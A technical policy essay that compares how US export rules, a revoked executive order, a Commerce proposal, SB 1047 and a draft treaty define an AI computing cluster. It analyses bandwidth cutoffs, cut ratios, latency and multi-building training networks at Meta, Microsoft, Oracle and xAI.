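Export law has used a physical test since October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted certain items intended for a "supercomputer" in China. Whether the restrictions apply depends partly on what counts as a supercomputer.

The current definition, on the Bureau of Industry and Security website as of August 2026, requires a computing system with at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, inside an envelope of 41,600 cubic feet or less. (A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second.) The agency explains that this volume is equivalent to 400 racks, each 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet high, which together cover 6,400 square feet of floor. The envelope may also include empty floor between racks and the adjacent floors of a multi-floor system.

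The definition is in effect a test of density. A total of 100 petaflops spread over 400 racks is a quarter of a petaflop per rack. A system with the same total in a much larger space falls outside the definition, unless some part of it fits 100 petaflops into the envelope. The definition has no cutoff for link speed and doesn't require the system to be in a single room.

The definition still depends indirectly on connectivity, because it applies to a "system", which the same rules define as a combination of items that "operate together to perform a function". A note adds that a supercomputer typically has thousands of "closely coupled" cores connected by networking technology. Two unrelated groups of machines in adjacent rooms might fit in one envelope without being one system. An exporter would have to judge whether they are one system from how the machines work together, without a numerical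 threshold.

Number formats make this threshold hard to compare with 10^20. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses shorter ones, which the same chip processes much faster.

In its answers to exporters' questions, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats each chip factory building as a separate facility, even when several buildings share a campus, an address and an owner. If one production line in a building is restricted, the whole building is restricted. BIS has therefore drawn the boundary by building for chip factories, by volume for supercomputers and by network for AI clusters, and the first two boundaries can be applied without information about cables.

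The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had considered network speed for export controls long before, and decided against it. By the early 2000s buyers could assemble powerful clusters from ordinary computers, and the formula that export officials used to rate computers no longer separated these clusters from specialized machines. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes the alternatives people had suggested since 1999, including counting processors and a formula with a term for the bandwidth of memory or of the links between processors. According to BIS, all of them "raised definitional problems" or required more confidential data from manufacturers than the old formula did.

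The replacement formula, which the 40 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls had agreed in 2005, has no term for links between processors. It multiplies each processor's 64-bit speed by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. The lower weight roughly accounts for ordinary processors doing less useful work in practice. The control level was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a computer reached at 2.5 teraflops with ordinary processors and at 0.83 teraflops with vector processors.

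Both objections from 2006 apply to AI clusters. A drafter has to define which links count, and the operator holds most of the data. The case for dealing with these problems is stronger now, because the 2006 rule was mostly for rating a computer that someone was shipping, while a registry of clusters requires a definition of where the computer ends.

### The same machines under each definition

The differences are clearest for two buildings with 60,000 H100s each. Measured by dense 16-bit performance, together they exceed the American threshold, but neither does alone, so whether they cross it depends on whether they are counted together. The table does not address how to measure connection speed, and it assumes that fast links join all the machines within each building.

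| Definition | Same campus, 400 Gbit/s links | Same campus, 200 Gbit/s links | Same campus, no link | Different cities, 400 Gbit/s links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Only if the campus is one "datacenter" | Only if the campus is one "datacenter" | Separate | Separate |
| Commerce proposal | Together | Separate | Separate | Together, if the link is "data center networking" |
| SB 1047 | Together | Together | Separate | Together, if the link is "data center networking" |
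| Draft treaty | Together | Together | Together only if "co-located" extends to a campus | Together |
| Epoch AI | Together | Together | Together | Separate |

The definitions disagree in every column. The last column matters most for a regulator of training, because the two buildings could exchange gradients over the links between them, but the order and the dataset both count them as separate clusters.

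Co-location is easy to check and limits how far a chain of links can extend a cluster, but someone has to decide whether the site is a building or a campus. A bandwidth test reflects what the machines can do together, but it requires the operator's data. Volume is the most precise of the physical tests and also the most arbitrary, because nothing about AI training changes at 41,600 cubic feet. The treaty's workload test comes closest to what regulators worry about. It also works better than a test of current use would, because machines "networked to perform" shared work can qualify on a day when they are doing something else. But it requires judging a network's purpose, which an operator can describe in more than one way.

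The Commerce proposal fits large training systems better than the other American texts do, because it can treat several buildings as one cluster and excludes a front end like Meta's. An explicit limit on how far a chain of links can extend would have been better than the phrase "data center networking".

| Text | What makes machines count together | Link cutoff | Size threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
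| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | One data center *and* fast links, direct or through other machines | Over 100 Gbit/s | 10^20 operations per second | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047, committee stage (2024) | Fast links, direct or through other machines | Over 100 Gbit/s | At least 10^20 operations per second | Vetoed September 2024 |
| Commerce proposal (2024) | Fast links, direct or through other machines | Over 300 Gbit/s | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity | Proposed September 2024; the order behind it is revoked |
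| Draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It | Co-location *or* bandwidth *or* being networked for shared workloads | Over 25 Gbit/s in total between computers | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Private draft, no legal force |
| Epoch AI dataset | One continuous campus | None | 1,000 H100-equivalents for systems after 2024 | Research dataset, no legal force |
| US export definition of "supercomputer" | One system within 41,600 cubic feet | None | 100 petaflops (64-bit) or 200 petaflops (32-bit) | In force as of August 2026 |

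## What does a bandwidth cutoff measure?

The wording that Commerce proposed in the Federal Register, "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s", doesn't specify what the 300 Gbit/s refers to. Two engineers applying it separately would agree on how to follow a chain of links, but they might disagree on which links are fast enough.

### Machines as points, links as lines

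The transitive test is easiest to understand as a drawing in which every machine is a point, and a line joins two points if the link between those machines is faster than the cutoff. A cluster is a connected component, meaning a group of points where lines lead from any point to any other and no line leads out of the group. Switches are points too, since most accelerators reach each other only through them, but they add no computing capacity. The cluster's capacity is the sum of its points' capacities, and the owner has to report it if the sum is over 10^20 operations per second.

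Suppose 400 Gbit/s links connect machine A to B and B to C, and a 200 Gbit/s link connects C to D. With a cutoff of 100 Gbit/s, all four machines are in one cluster. With a cutoff of 300 Gbit/s, the link between C and D no longer counts, so D is on its own. A and C are in the same cluster in both cases, although no cable runs directly between them.

Raising the cutoff can split clusters but never merge them, while adding a cable can only merge them. To find a cluster, a program starts at any machine and follows every link that meets the cutoff, marking machines until it can reach no new ones. A laptop can do this for 100,000 machines, given a list of the links and their speeds.

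A bandwidth cutoff places two machines in the same cluster if a chain of links connects them and every link in it exceeds the cutoff, even if the chain has thirty links and thousands of other machines use it too. Statisticians call this method of grouping data single-linkage clustering. It is notorious for chaining, in which a few stray points between two large groups are enough to merge them.

In many networks, the slowest link in such a chain is the machine's own. AMD's *Reference Network Design Architecture* (2025) describes the classic "fat tree" layout, in which each switch has at least as much bandwidth upward as all the connections below it combined, so links closer to the core have more bandwidth. If a machine's own link passes the cutoff, the links higher up usually pass too. The cutoff then mostly measures how fast a machine connects to its first switch, not how fast two distant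 machines can exchange data.

### Per port, per GPU or per node?

Commerce's text specifies how to count operations but not how to measure bandwidth, and it defines "company" and "United States" but not "machine". The 2023 order used the same phrase with a cutoff of 100 Gbit/s. Official guidance on either text is now unlikely, since a later order in the Federal Register (2025) told officials to review all government actions taken under the revoked 2023 order.

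Some of the largest training networks would fall short of the cutoff if a single port or cable had to exceed it, which is the most obvious reading. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al., 2026) describes networks on which OpenAI and Microsoft train models. Each network card has up to 800 Gbit/s of bandwidth, but the engineers split this across four or eight slower ports and connect each port to a separate set of switches. The table compares two of the large training clusters (A and B) and two small test clusters (C and D).

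| Cluster | Bandwidth per card | Ports per card | Port over 100 Gbit/s? | Port over 300 Gbit/s? | Card over 300 Gbit/s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 Gbit/s | 4 × 200 Gbit/s | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | 800 Gbit/s | 8 × 100 Gbit/s | No | No | Yes |
| C | 400 Gbit/s | 4 × 100 Gbit/s | No | No | Yes |
| D | 400 Gbit/s | 1 × 400 Gbit/s | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI ran a training job on 50,000 GPUs in cluster A. At the speed of a Blackwell B200, those GPUs perform about 1.1 × 10^20 operations per second, which is above the reporting threshold. But if the 300 Gbit/s cutoff applies to ports, no link in the scale-out network meets it, and each NVLink group counts as a separate cluster. Cluster B would not meet even the older cutoff, because its ports run at exactly 100 Gbit/s and the order required "over" that speed.

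The engineers had good reasons to use slow ports. A 51.2 Tbit/s switch can offer 64 ports at 800 Gbit/s or 512 at 100 Gbit/s. With 512 ports per switch, two layers of switches can connect 131,072 GPUs, whereas three layers with 64 ports per switch reach only 65,536. According to Araujo and colleagues, the eight-port design also needs two-thirds as many optical parts and three-fifths as many switches as the three-layer design, and a broken link does less damage. Each GPU has the same bandwidth in both designs, so the result of applying a per-port cutoff would depend on how the engineers configured the switches.

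Counting by cable doesn't help much. In cluster A, an optical module on a network card carries four 200 Gbit/s links from that card, while a module on a switch can carry four links to four different nodes.

Whether a network meets a per-machine cutoff depends on what counts as a machine. Meta's front-end network, with 200 Gbit/s per GPU, fails a 300 Gbit/s cutoff if each GPU is a machine. If the machine is a node with two such GPUs, it has 400 Gbit/s and passes. With eight GPUs per node, even 50 Gbit/s per GPU would pass. Commerce's cutoff therefore excludes this front end, as assumed in the comparison of definitions, only if each GPU counts as a machine.

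The measured bandwidth also depends on whether the rule counts one direction or both. If it adds both directions together, as NVIDIA does for NVLink, the 200 Gbit/s front end counts as 400 Gbit/s.

Usable speed can also differ from installed speed. Araujo and colleagues measured about 770 Gbit/s between two machines with 800 Gbit/s cards, so overhead was small. Failures matter more. If one of the four ports on a cluster C card fails, the card drops to 300 Gbit/s, which is no longer "greater than 300". In cluster A, links between switches constantly fail and recover, and the operators leave them in service because the network cards send data around a broken link. If a definition used the speed at a given moment, the size of the cluster would change from one minute to the next. The rated speed of the installed hardware is a much better basis, and an inspector can look it up in a data sheet.

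Rated speed also overstates the bandwidth a machine gets when many others are sending data. Suppose each GPU has a 400 Gbit/s card and the network layer above it is oversubscribed 2.8:1. If every GPU sends data through that layer at once, each gets 400 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 143 Gbit/s, which is above the order's cutoff but below Commerce's.

The cutoff could also apply to the total bandwidth between groups of machines, but then someone has to choose the groups before measuring. The draft treaty's test has this problem because it adds up the bandwidth between separate computers, and ordinary office connections exceed 25 Gbit/s in total if enough computers are counted.

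### Two halls and one cable

Even if a drafter settles all these questions, the transitive test has a more basic weakness. Take two data halls with 60,000 H100s each. Every chip has a single 400 Gbit/s port on the scale-out network, and the network inside each hall has no oversubscription. Each hall can therefore send

60,000 × 400 Gbit/s = 24 petabits per second (Pbit/s).

Without a link between them, the halls are two clusters, each below the reporting threshold. If one 400 Gbit/s cable connects a switch in one hall to a switch in the other, it exceeds both American cutoffs, so the halls become one cluster, which the owner has to report.

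That cable carries 1/60,000 of what a hall can send. If all the chips in one hall used it at once, each would get 6.7 megabits per second, the speed of a slow home internet connection.

If the cutoff applies to each port, the test can rank two designs in the wrong order. A thousand 100 Gbit/s links between the halls have 250 times the bandwidth of the single cable, but the halls would still count as separate clusters because no link exceeds 100 Gbit/s.

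### Measuring the cut

A better measure would take account of all the links between two groups and the number of chips that share them. Engineers call a division of a network into two groups a cut. The cut bandwidth is the total bandwidth, in one direction, of all the links that cross it. Dividing that by what the smaller group could send gives a ratio:

*r* = cut bandwidth ÷ (chips in the smaller group × bandwidth per chip).

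At *r* = 1, every chip in the smaller group can send data to the other group at full speed at the same time. The formula uses the smaller group because the larger one can't usefully send more than the smaller one can receive. For example, a single node of eight H100s with all its ports connected to a hall has *r* = 1. If the formula used the hall's 60,000 chips instead, the ratio would be 1/7,500 and the node would wrongly look almost disconnected.

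The ratio is the inverse of oversubscription. At 2.8:1, *r* is 1/2.8, or about 36%. (A rule should define it as a fraction, because the colon notation isn't standard. AMD puts demand from below first and capacity above second, so 1:1.16 means spare capacity. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, write 1:2.8 for oversubscription in Meta's network, which in AMD's notation would be a generous surplus.)

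A model with a trillion parameters illustrates what the ratio means for training. At two bytes each, its gradients total 2 TB, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Dividing that number by the cut bandwidth gives the time to send the gradients across the cut once, in one direction.

| 400 Gbit/s links between the halls | Cut bandwidth | Ratio *r* | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 Tbit/s | 1/60,000 | 40 seconds |
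| 100 | 40 Tbit/s | 1/600 | 0.4 seconds |
| 1,000 | 400 Tbit/s | 1/60 | 40 milliseconds |
| About 21,400 | 8.6 Pbit/s | 1/2.8 | 1.9 milliseconds |
| 60,000 | 24 Pbit/s | 1 | 0.7 milliseconds |

Every row counts as one cluster under the transitive test, but the time for the exchange varies by a factor of 60,000. The Meta job that ran across several buildings exchanged gradients about every 20 seconds. At that pace, a job on the two halls would spend far more time waiting than calculating if they were joined by a single cable, but would lose about 2% of its time with 100 cables.

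These times assume that each hall has already pooled its own gradients, so only one combined set has to leave, and that the other hall's set travels in the opposite direction at the same time. They also assume that every link is fully and evenly used, with no delay, overhead or other traffic. The last two rows are the least realistic, because pooling the gradients within a hall takes longer than sending them between halls. If each copy of the model occupies 1,000 chips, each chip holds 2 GB of gradients and needs about 40 milliseconds at 50 GB/s to pool them with the other copies in its hall. Widening the connection beyond 1,000 links would then save very little time.

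### How high does the ratio have to be?

The ratio a joint job needs depends on which traffic crosses the cut. If the 120,000 chips ran expert parallelism across both halls and each sent data evenly to all the others, half of the data would cross the cut, so full speed would require *r* = 1/2.

Data parallelism needs far less. If each copy of the model uses 1,000 chips, the two halls together hold 120 copies. Each chip exchanges gradients only with the chips in the same position in the other copies. A ring linking those 120 chips has to cross to the other hall and back only once. One cable per ring can handle both crossings, because it carries data in both directions, and it carries no more data than any other link in the ring. There are 1,000 rings, so 1,000 cables are enough for the exchange to run at full speed, even though *r* is only 1/60.

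McClure and colleagues reach a compatible result for AllGather, a common exchange in which every chip ends up with the data of all the others. Its speed depends more on the bandwidth of each chip's own connection than on the bandwidth of the whole network. For AllReduce, the operation that pools gradients, they find that delay is the main limit. Their model is simple (it ignores queues, for example), but these results are another reason not to expect one ratio to predict training speed.

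If the operator accepts some loss of speed, the required ratio falls further. Suppose a step takes 20 seconds and the exchange is allowed to add 5%, or one second. Sending 2 TB in one second requires 16 Tbit/s, or 40 cables, so *r* = 1/1,500.

A cutoff of 1/10 would treat these halls as separate even though they can train together with almost no loss. It would also split a scale-up group, which is clearly a single cluster. The basic layout of Google's large TPU groups is a torus in which each chip has six links. Cutting a torus of 20 × 20 × 20 chips in half severs two layers of 400 links each, because the edges wrap around. The 4,000 chips in each half have 24,000 links' worth of bandwidth, so *r* is 800 ÷ 24,000, or 1/30. By this measure, the two halves are less connected than two buildings at 2.8:1.

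A value near 1/1,000 would suit the two halls, but that depends on the assumed 2 TB and 20 seconds. Smaller halls would still have to exchange 2 TB of gradients. With 6,000 chips per hall, a ratio of 1/1,000 provides only 2.4 Tbit/s, so the exchange takes almost seven seconds.

Experiments haven't produced a universal number either. In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic of real jobs and calculated how long each would take on faster and slower networks. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 128 GPUs, training slowed sharply below 200 Gbit/s, with each step taking roughly twice as long at 100 Gbit/s. Speeds above 800 Gbit/s brought little further improvement. For xAI's Grok-1, a mixture-of-experts model, on 4,096 GPUs, bandwidth made almost no difference. The two jobs ran on different hardware, so the models don't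 account for the whole contrast. The calculations also vary the speed of every link between nodes, not just the connection between two halls. Bonato and colleagues call the trade-off between network and model performance "not well studied", and there seems to be no published ratio at which two groups of chips stop being able to train together.

Their Grok results also show that a measure based only on bandwidth leaves out the effect of delay. When they raised the delay between nodes from 4 microseconds to 1 millisecond, the predicted running time of the recorded job rose from about 11 seconds to 31. A signal in optical fiber travels roughly 200 km in a millisecond, so two regions that far apart could have a ratio of 1 and still run that job poorly. The calculation probably overstates the slowdown for two sites, because it delays every message between nodes, including those that would stay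 within a site, and doesn't let the software rearrange the work. On 16 GPUs, the same delay added less than 0.3% to the running time.

### Which cut?

The ratio also depends on where one cuts the network, even if the machines and cables stay the same. Between the two halls with a single cable, it is 1/60,000. If one group instead contains half the chips from each hall and the other contains the rest, the cut runs through both halls. Neither hall is oversubscribed internally, so half of each hall can send 12 Pbit/s to the other half, for a total of 24 Pbit/s. The smaller group has 60,000 chips, so *r* is 1.

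A rule would therefore have to specify the cut or require the one with the lowest ratio. The lowest ratio can be hard to find, because there are 2^14,999 − 1 ways to split 15,000 nodes into two groups, and no known fast method finds the exact minimum in every network. But data centers are regular enough that an engineer can guess the candidates, which are the boundaries between racks, zones, halls and buildings.

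Bandwidth may not drop where a regulator expects. Si and colleagues report the same oversubscription ratio between zones inside a Meta building as between buildings, so any cutoff on that ratio that separated the buildings would also split each building into zones.

### The two halls under each definition

The next table applies the definitions to the two halls when they are connected by one cable or by about 21,400 (2.8:1), and when they are in the same data center or in distant regions. It uses rated speed per port in one direction. The ratio rows use 1/1,000 only as an illustration.

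| Definition | Shared site required? | One cable, same data center | 21,400 cables, same data center | One cable, distant regions | 21,400 cables, distant regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Yes | Together | Together | Separate | Separate |
| Commerce proposal | No | Together | Together | Together, if the link is "data center networking" | Together, on the same condition |
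| SB 1047 | No | Together | Together | Together, on the same condition | Together, on the same condition |
| Draft treaty | No, but a shared building is enough | Together | Together | Together | Together |
| Ratio of at least 1/1,000 | No | Separate | Together | Separate | Together |
| Ratio of at least 1/1,000 and a shared site | Yes | Separate | Together | Separate | Separate |

None of the four legal texts distinguishes one cable from 21,400. The site condition changes the result only for distant regions, where the halls count as separate however well the operator connects them.

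Without a site condition, the chain can become very long. A cloud provider with ten regions, each with 12,000 H100s and about 12% of the reporting threshold, could join them in a row with nine 400 Gbit/s links. The regions at the two ends might be on different continents. If long-distance links count, the provider owns a single cluster of 120,000 chips and 1.19 × 10^20 operations per second, although each link would take 40 seconds to transmit the gradients of a trillion-parameter model.

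For the long link to join regions into one cluster, the connections between it and the GPUs at both ends must also meet the cutoff. Suppose the provider's regions connect through front-end networks like Meta's, at 200 Gbit/s per GPU. That meets SB 1047's cutoff of 100 Gbit/s, so all ten regions would be one cluster. Under Commerce's cutoff of 300 Gbit/s, the result depends on what counts as a machine, which the wording leaves ambiguous. If each GPU is a machine, its connection is too slow and the regions are separate clusters. If a machine is a node with two GPUs, it has 400 Gbit/s and the regions are one cluster.

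## When do several buildings form one cluster?

Operators now build training networks that span several buildings, and Meta has described its own in unusual detail. Bandwidth and delay change at different points between a rack and a GPU in another building.

### Meta's network, layer by layer

Si and colleagues describe the network Meta used to train its Llama 4 models on clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. Each building has three layers of switches. The lowest connects the GPUs in a rack, the middle one connects the racks in a zone, and the top one connects the zones. Meta links the top-layer switches of each building directly to those of every other building, without a fourth layer between them, so five buildings would need links between ten pairs of buildings.

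| Message between GPUs in | Highest switches on the path | Oversubscription | Delay relative to one rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same rack | Rack | None stated | 1 |
| Different racks in one zone | Zone | None stated | 7 |
| Different zones in one building | Building | 2.8:1 | 15 |
| Different buildings | Building, at both ends | 2.8:1 | 30 |

Delay doubles when data leaves a building, although the oversubscription ratio stays the same. But delay also roughly doubles when data moves between zones, and the biggest jump comes when data leaves the rack. Si and colleagues attribute these increases mainly to longer cables and the time data spends in each switch.

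Meta lowered the ratio between zones from 7:1 in the network for Llama 3, the previous generation of models, to 2.8:1 so that larger jobs could use more kinds of parallelism across zones. For a GPU with a 400 Gbit/s card, this raises its share of the bandwidth between zones from 57 to 143 Gbit/s when every GPU sends at once. A rule with a cutoff of 100 Gbit/s per GPU, measured this way, would have counted the zones as separate clusters in the old network and as one cluster in the new one. That seems right, since the upgrade changed what the zones could do together.

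Meta can also add buildings to this network over time. A company could therefore cross a reporting threshold without buying any chips, by connecting two buildings that were each below it. A duty to report has to apply when a company connects buildings as well as when it buys hardware.

### What crosses between buildings

The training software that Salpekar and colleagues describe keeps each copy of the model on roughly 5,000 to 10,000 GPUs within one zone or building, so only gradients have to cross between buildings.

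This arrangement also reduces the training time lost to failures. Based on Meta's data, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. If every GPU had to restart each time, recovery would take 10 minutes and the cluster would be training only 44% of the time. With separate copies, only the copy with the broken machine restarts, and the others carry on. Salpekar and colleagues report that this cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises the training time to 80%. A run organized this way could probably continue for a while without one of its buildings, even though they are all training the same model.

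Even sending gradients over the longer links caused problems at first. NVIDIA's standard communication software copies data through an intermediate buffer in small pieces, and the sender has to wait for messages from the receiver. Si and colleagues found that the delay between buildings lengthened these waits and slowed transfers. Their replacement sends data directly from one GPU's memory to another's after a single control message. It also limits how much data can be in transit at once, with separate limits for connections within a rack, within a zone, within a building and between buildings. The most distant connections get the highest limits because a long link needs more data in transit to stay busy.

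How well two buildings work as one cluster depends partly on software. A definition based on cables and switches would have produced the same result before and after Meta rewrote its software. This is tolerable for a rule about capacity, because an operator can install better software much faster than new fiber.

### Five buildings and one threshold

Meta's cluster of about 83,000 GB200 GPUs spans five buildings, and whether it exceeds 10^20 operations per second can depend on whether those buildings are counted as one cluster. Ardestani and colleagues put each building at about 30 megawatts, with four data halls.

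The calculation needs a speed per chip. NVIDIA lists 360 petaflops of 16-bit performance for 72 GPUs, or 5 × 10^15 operations per second for each. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, gives 2.5 × 10^15 for dense operations. The factor of two matches the sparsity shortcut in NVIDIA's H100 figures, so 2.5 × 10^15 is the right number for a threshold that excludes sparsity. (The B200, a version of the same chip, runs at 2.25 × 10^15, which would lower the totals by a tenth.)

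If Meta divided the GPUs equally, each building has 16,600 of them:

16,600 × 2.5 × 10^15 ≈ 4.2 × 10^19 operations per second.

The table gives the totals for different numbers of buildings in units of 10^20 operations per second. A value above 1 exceeds the American threshold.

| Buildings counted together | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 1.66 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.66 | 3.32 |
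| 3 | 1.25 | 2.49 | 4.98 |
| 5 | 2.08 | 4.15 | 8.30 |

At 16 or 8 bits, no building reaches the threshold alone, but all five together easily do. At 4 bits, each building exceeds it, so where the boundary is drawn affects only the number of clusters Meta would report and their size. Meta also runs the chips below their maximum power. It projects that limiting them to 1,000 watts instead of 1,200 reduces performance by about 5%, which is too little to move any of these totals across the threshold.

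There is good evidence that the five buildings are one training system in practice as well as in design. Ardestani and colleagues define the cluster's performance as the speed of large-scale pre-training that uses every available GPU. When most of the GPUs work on one job, they pause to exchange data at the same moments, which five unrelated clusters would have no reason to do. These pauses make the whole site's power draw swing up and down, so Meta now fills them with dummy calculations.

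The site is also part of a planned 1-gigawatt build-out. With the same chips and power per chip, the full build-out would have about 550,000 GPUs, for a total of 1.4 × 10^21 operations per second, 14 times the threshold.

### Prometheus

Meta's Prometheus, a larger cluster, will span several buildings and have a capacity of 1 gigawatt. Meta published a description of the network before the cluster was complete. In that design, each building connects to an extra layer of large switches, called the backend aggregation layer, rather than directly to the other buildings. This layer also connects to the aggregation layers of other regions.

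There may be no oversubscription inside a building. Meta (2025) reports that one of its new network designs connects up to 18,432 accelerators at full bandwidth, and that it has built clusters of this type the size of an entire data-center building. The aggregation layer can connect several such buildings, five in one of Meta's examples. Bandwidth drops at the building's edge, where oversubscription is typically about 4.5:1. In an example using Meta's other new design, the ratio is 4.98:1.

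With 4.5:1 oversubscription, a GPU with 800 Gbit/s of back-end bandwidth gets 178 Gbit/s when every GPU sends data out of the building at once. That is slightly less than the 200 Gbit/s each GPU has on the front-end network of the five-building cluster. A drafter who wants to include the back end and exclude the front end can find a speed threshold that separates them inside a building, but the same threshold may not separate them where traffic leaves the building.

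Meta gives the capacity between two regions as 16 to 48 Pbit/s, equivalent to 20,000 to 60,000 links of 800 Gbit/s. To put this in proportion, take five full buildings of the type described above, again with 800 Gbit/s per GPU. Together they can send this much into the aggregation layer:

5 × 18,432 × 800 Gbit/s ÷ 4.5 ≈ 16 Pbit/s.

The lowest capacity between two regions would be enough to carry all of it. This comparison combines figures from different parts of Meta's network, and Meta says that oversubscription between aggregation layers varies with the region and the links. Still, it suggests that a building can be about as well connected to another region as to another building, at least in bandwidth. At 16 Pbit/s, sending the gradients of a trillion-parameter model would take 1 millisecond.

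Meta's use of the word "region" is ambiguous, which makes the term risky to use in a rule. Ardestani and colleagues use it for the site with five buildings. The description of Prometheus places several buildings in "a single larger region" but also presents the aggregation layer as a way to join regions into one cluster. If a rule drew the cluster boundary at the region, the cluster could span a few hundred meters or a few hundred kilometers.

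### What distance does to a link

Optical parts differ in reach. Meta has a version for links up to 500 meters, which covers most connections inside a data center, and widely uses a 3-kilometer version in both its back-end and front-end networks. Meta can therefore connect neighboring buildings with parts it already buys in bulk. Links between cities need different, more expensive equipment.

The delay from distance itself is about 5 milliseconds per 1,000 km, as Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering*, note. That is 10 microseconds over 2 km and half a millisecond over 100 km. Whether this matters depends on how often the machines have to wait for it:

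- Tensor parallelism needs about four exchanges per layer. In a model with 100 layers, crossing 2 km each time would add at least 4 milliseconds for every mini-batch of text, and crossing 100 km would add at least 200 milliseconds. A training step can contain many mini-batches.
- Gradients have to be pooled once per step. In a ring that passes through two sites, a piece of data crosses between them about four times, which adds 2 milliseconds over 100 km. In a step of 20 seconds, that is 0.01%.

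Distance causes more serious trouble in the switches. Training networks commonly use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card writes data straight into another machine's memory. RDMA works badly when switches lose data, so many operators make their networks lossless. When a switch's buffer (its temporary memory) starts to fill up, the switch signals the sender to pause. The signal takes time to arrive, and the sender keeps transmitting until it does. The data already in the fiber then still has to go somewhere. The switch therefore needs enough free buffer for everything the link can deliver during a round trip:

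buffer = link speed × round-trip time.

A 400 Gbit/s link carries 50 GB/s, which gives these amounts:

| Distance | One-way delay | Data in the fiber | Buffer for one lossless link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 10 microseconds | 0.5 MB | 1 MB |
| 100 km | 0.5 milliseconds | 25 MB | 50 MB |
| 1,000 km | 5 milliseconds | 250 MB | 500 MB |

The last row agrees with the 500 MB that Scazzariello and colleagues give for the same speed and delay. They say this is more than ordinary switches can hold. The 500 MB covers only one link and one class of traffic, so a switch with many links needs far more memory than the table shows. With 128 such links, it would need 128 MB at 2 km and 6.4 GB at 100 km.

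Operators can buy switches with much larger buffers, as Meta does for its aggregation layer. Meta also places that layer close to the buildings it serves, so that no long cable connects to the switches inside them, which have small buffers in one of the two designs. Switches with large buffers cost more per port and use more power. According to Scazzariello and colleagues, operators generally accept data loss on long-distance links and resend what is lost.

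Resending lost data can be slow. Scazzariello and colleagues simulated two data centers with 32 GPUs each and a one-way delay of 5 milliseconds. A 250 MB transfer from one site reached the other during a burst of local traffic, and the network lost about 91% of it. The transfer took 32.5 milliseconds, 1.64 times as long as it would have without the burst. They then simulated a system that catches data that would otherwise be lost, stores it in spare memory near its destination, and passes it on after the burst. The system shortened whole training steps by up to about 5%.

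If fixing the problem saves 5%, the problem was not preventing training across the two sites. The simulated clusters are tiny, and the worst collisions may be rarer or more frequent at full scale, but the result fits what operators do. Scazzariello and colleagues cite Google and OpenAI as having already trained models across separate sites. A distance limit in a legal definition therefore can't rest on the claim that distant machines can't share a job. It could rest on the weaker claim that an ordinary building network extends a few kilometers with little change, whereas a longer connection takes special equipment that an operator buys for a purpose.

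### Microsoft, Oracle and xAI

Microsoft has a two-level arrangement. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), each Fairwater data center runs "a single, coherent cluster" of NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, connected by two layers of Ethernet switches at 800 Gbit/s. The building has two stories to shorten the cables between racks. Microsoft says the design can hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs. About 40,000 GB200s are enough for 10^20 dense 16-bit operations per second, so one fully equipped Fairwater data center would exceed the threshold on its own.

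A dedicated long-distance network, the AI WAN, joins the Fairwater sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* reports that the Atlanta data center began operating in October 2025 and is directly connected to the one in Wisconsin. A Microsoft manager quoted there describes a network of sites supporting "one complex job". In a more cautious passage, Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, says companies need to be able to train across regions, and that no other company has run into the problem because none has reached Microsoft's scale. *Infinite scale* presents the network as a way to move many kinds of work between sites and keep the GPUs busy.

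Moving separate jobs to whichever site has free GPUs takes far less bandwidth than training one model across two sites. Microsoft says it has deployed 120,000 miles of fiber, but the bandwidth between its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites can't be calculated from that length. Its claim that the AI WAN extends the scale-up network as well as the scale-out network is hard to take literally. The two sites are about 1,000 km apart, so data takes at least 5 milliseconds to travel between them, while tensor-parallel exchanges can be 1.5 milliseconds apart even in a small model.

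Oracle (2025) announced Zettascale10, which connects GPUs in several data centers on a campus into one cluster, within a radius of two kilometers. Buildings at opposite edges of that circle would be 4 km apart, and a signal between them would take 20 microseconds each way. Each network card connects to several separate sets of switches, which removes one layer of switches from the path. As in a rail-only network, a regulator would have to trace connections through the cards to see that these sets of switches serve one cluster.

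Oracle developed the design for the campus in Abilene, Texas, where it is building computing capacity for OpenAI, and was deploying it there at the time of the announcement. The largest numbers are targets. Oracle planned to offer clusters of up to 800,000 GPUs in the second half of 2026, and it warns in its press release that readers should not rely on such plans. Oracle also advertises 16 zettaflops, or 1.6 × 10^22 operations per second. That is 2 × 10^16 per GPU, which is NVIDIA's headline figure for a GB200 on 4-bit numbers with sparsity. With dense 16-bit numbers, the total would be an eighth as large, around 2 × 10^21, which is still 20 times the threshold.

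xAI's sites around Memphis, Tennessee, fit the usual categories least well. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and describes the sites in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a document for investors. It defines Colossus as one data center in Memphis. Colossus II refers to data centers in Memphis and in Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi, which are "part of our coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". The words "part of" leave open whether the first Colossus belongs to the same cluster. Cleanview, an energy-data firm, lists four properties at separate addresses, including a power plant, and calls all of them one campus.

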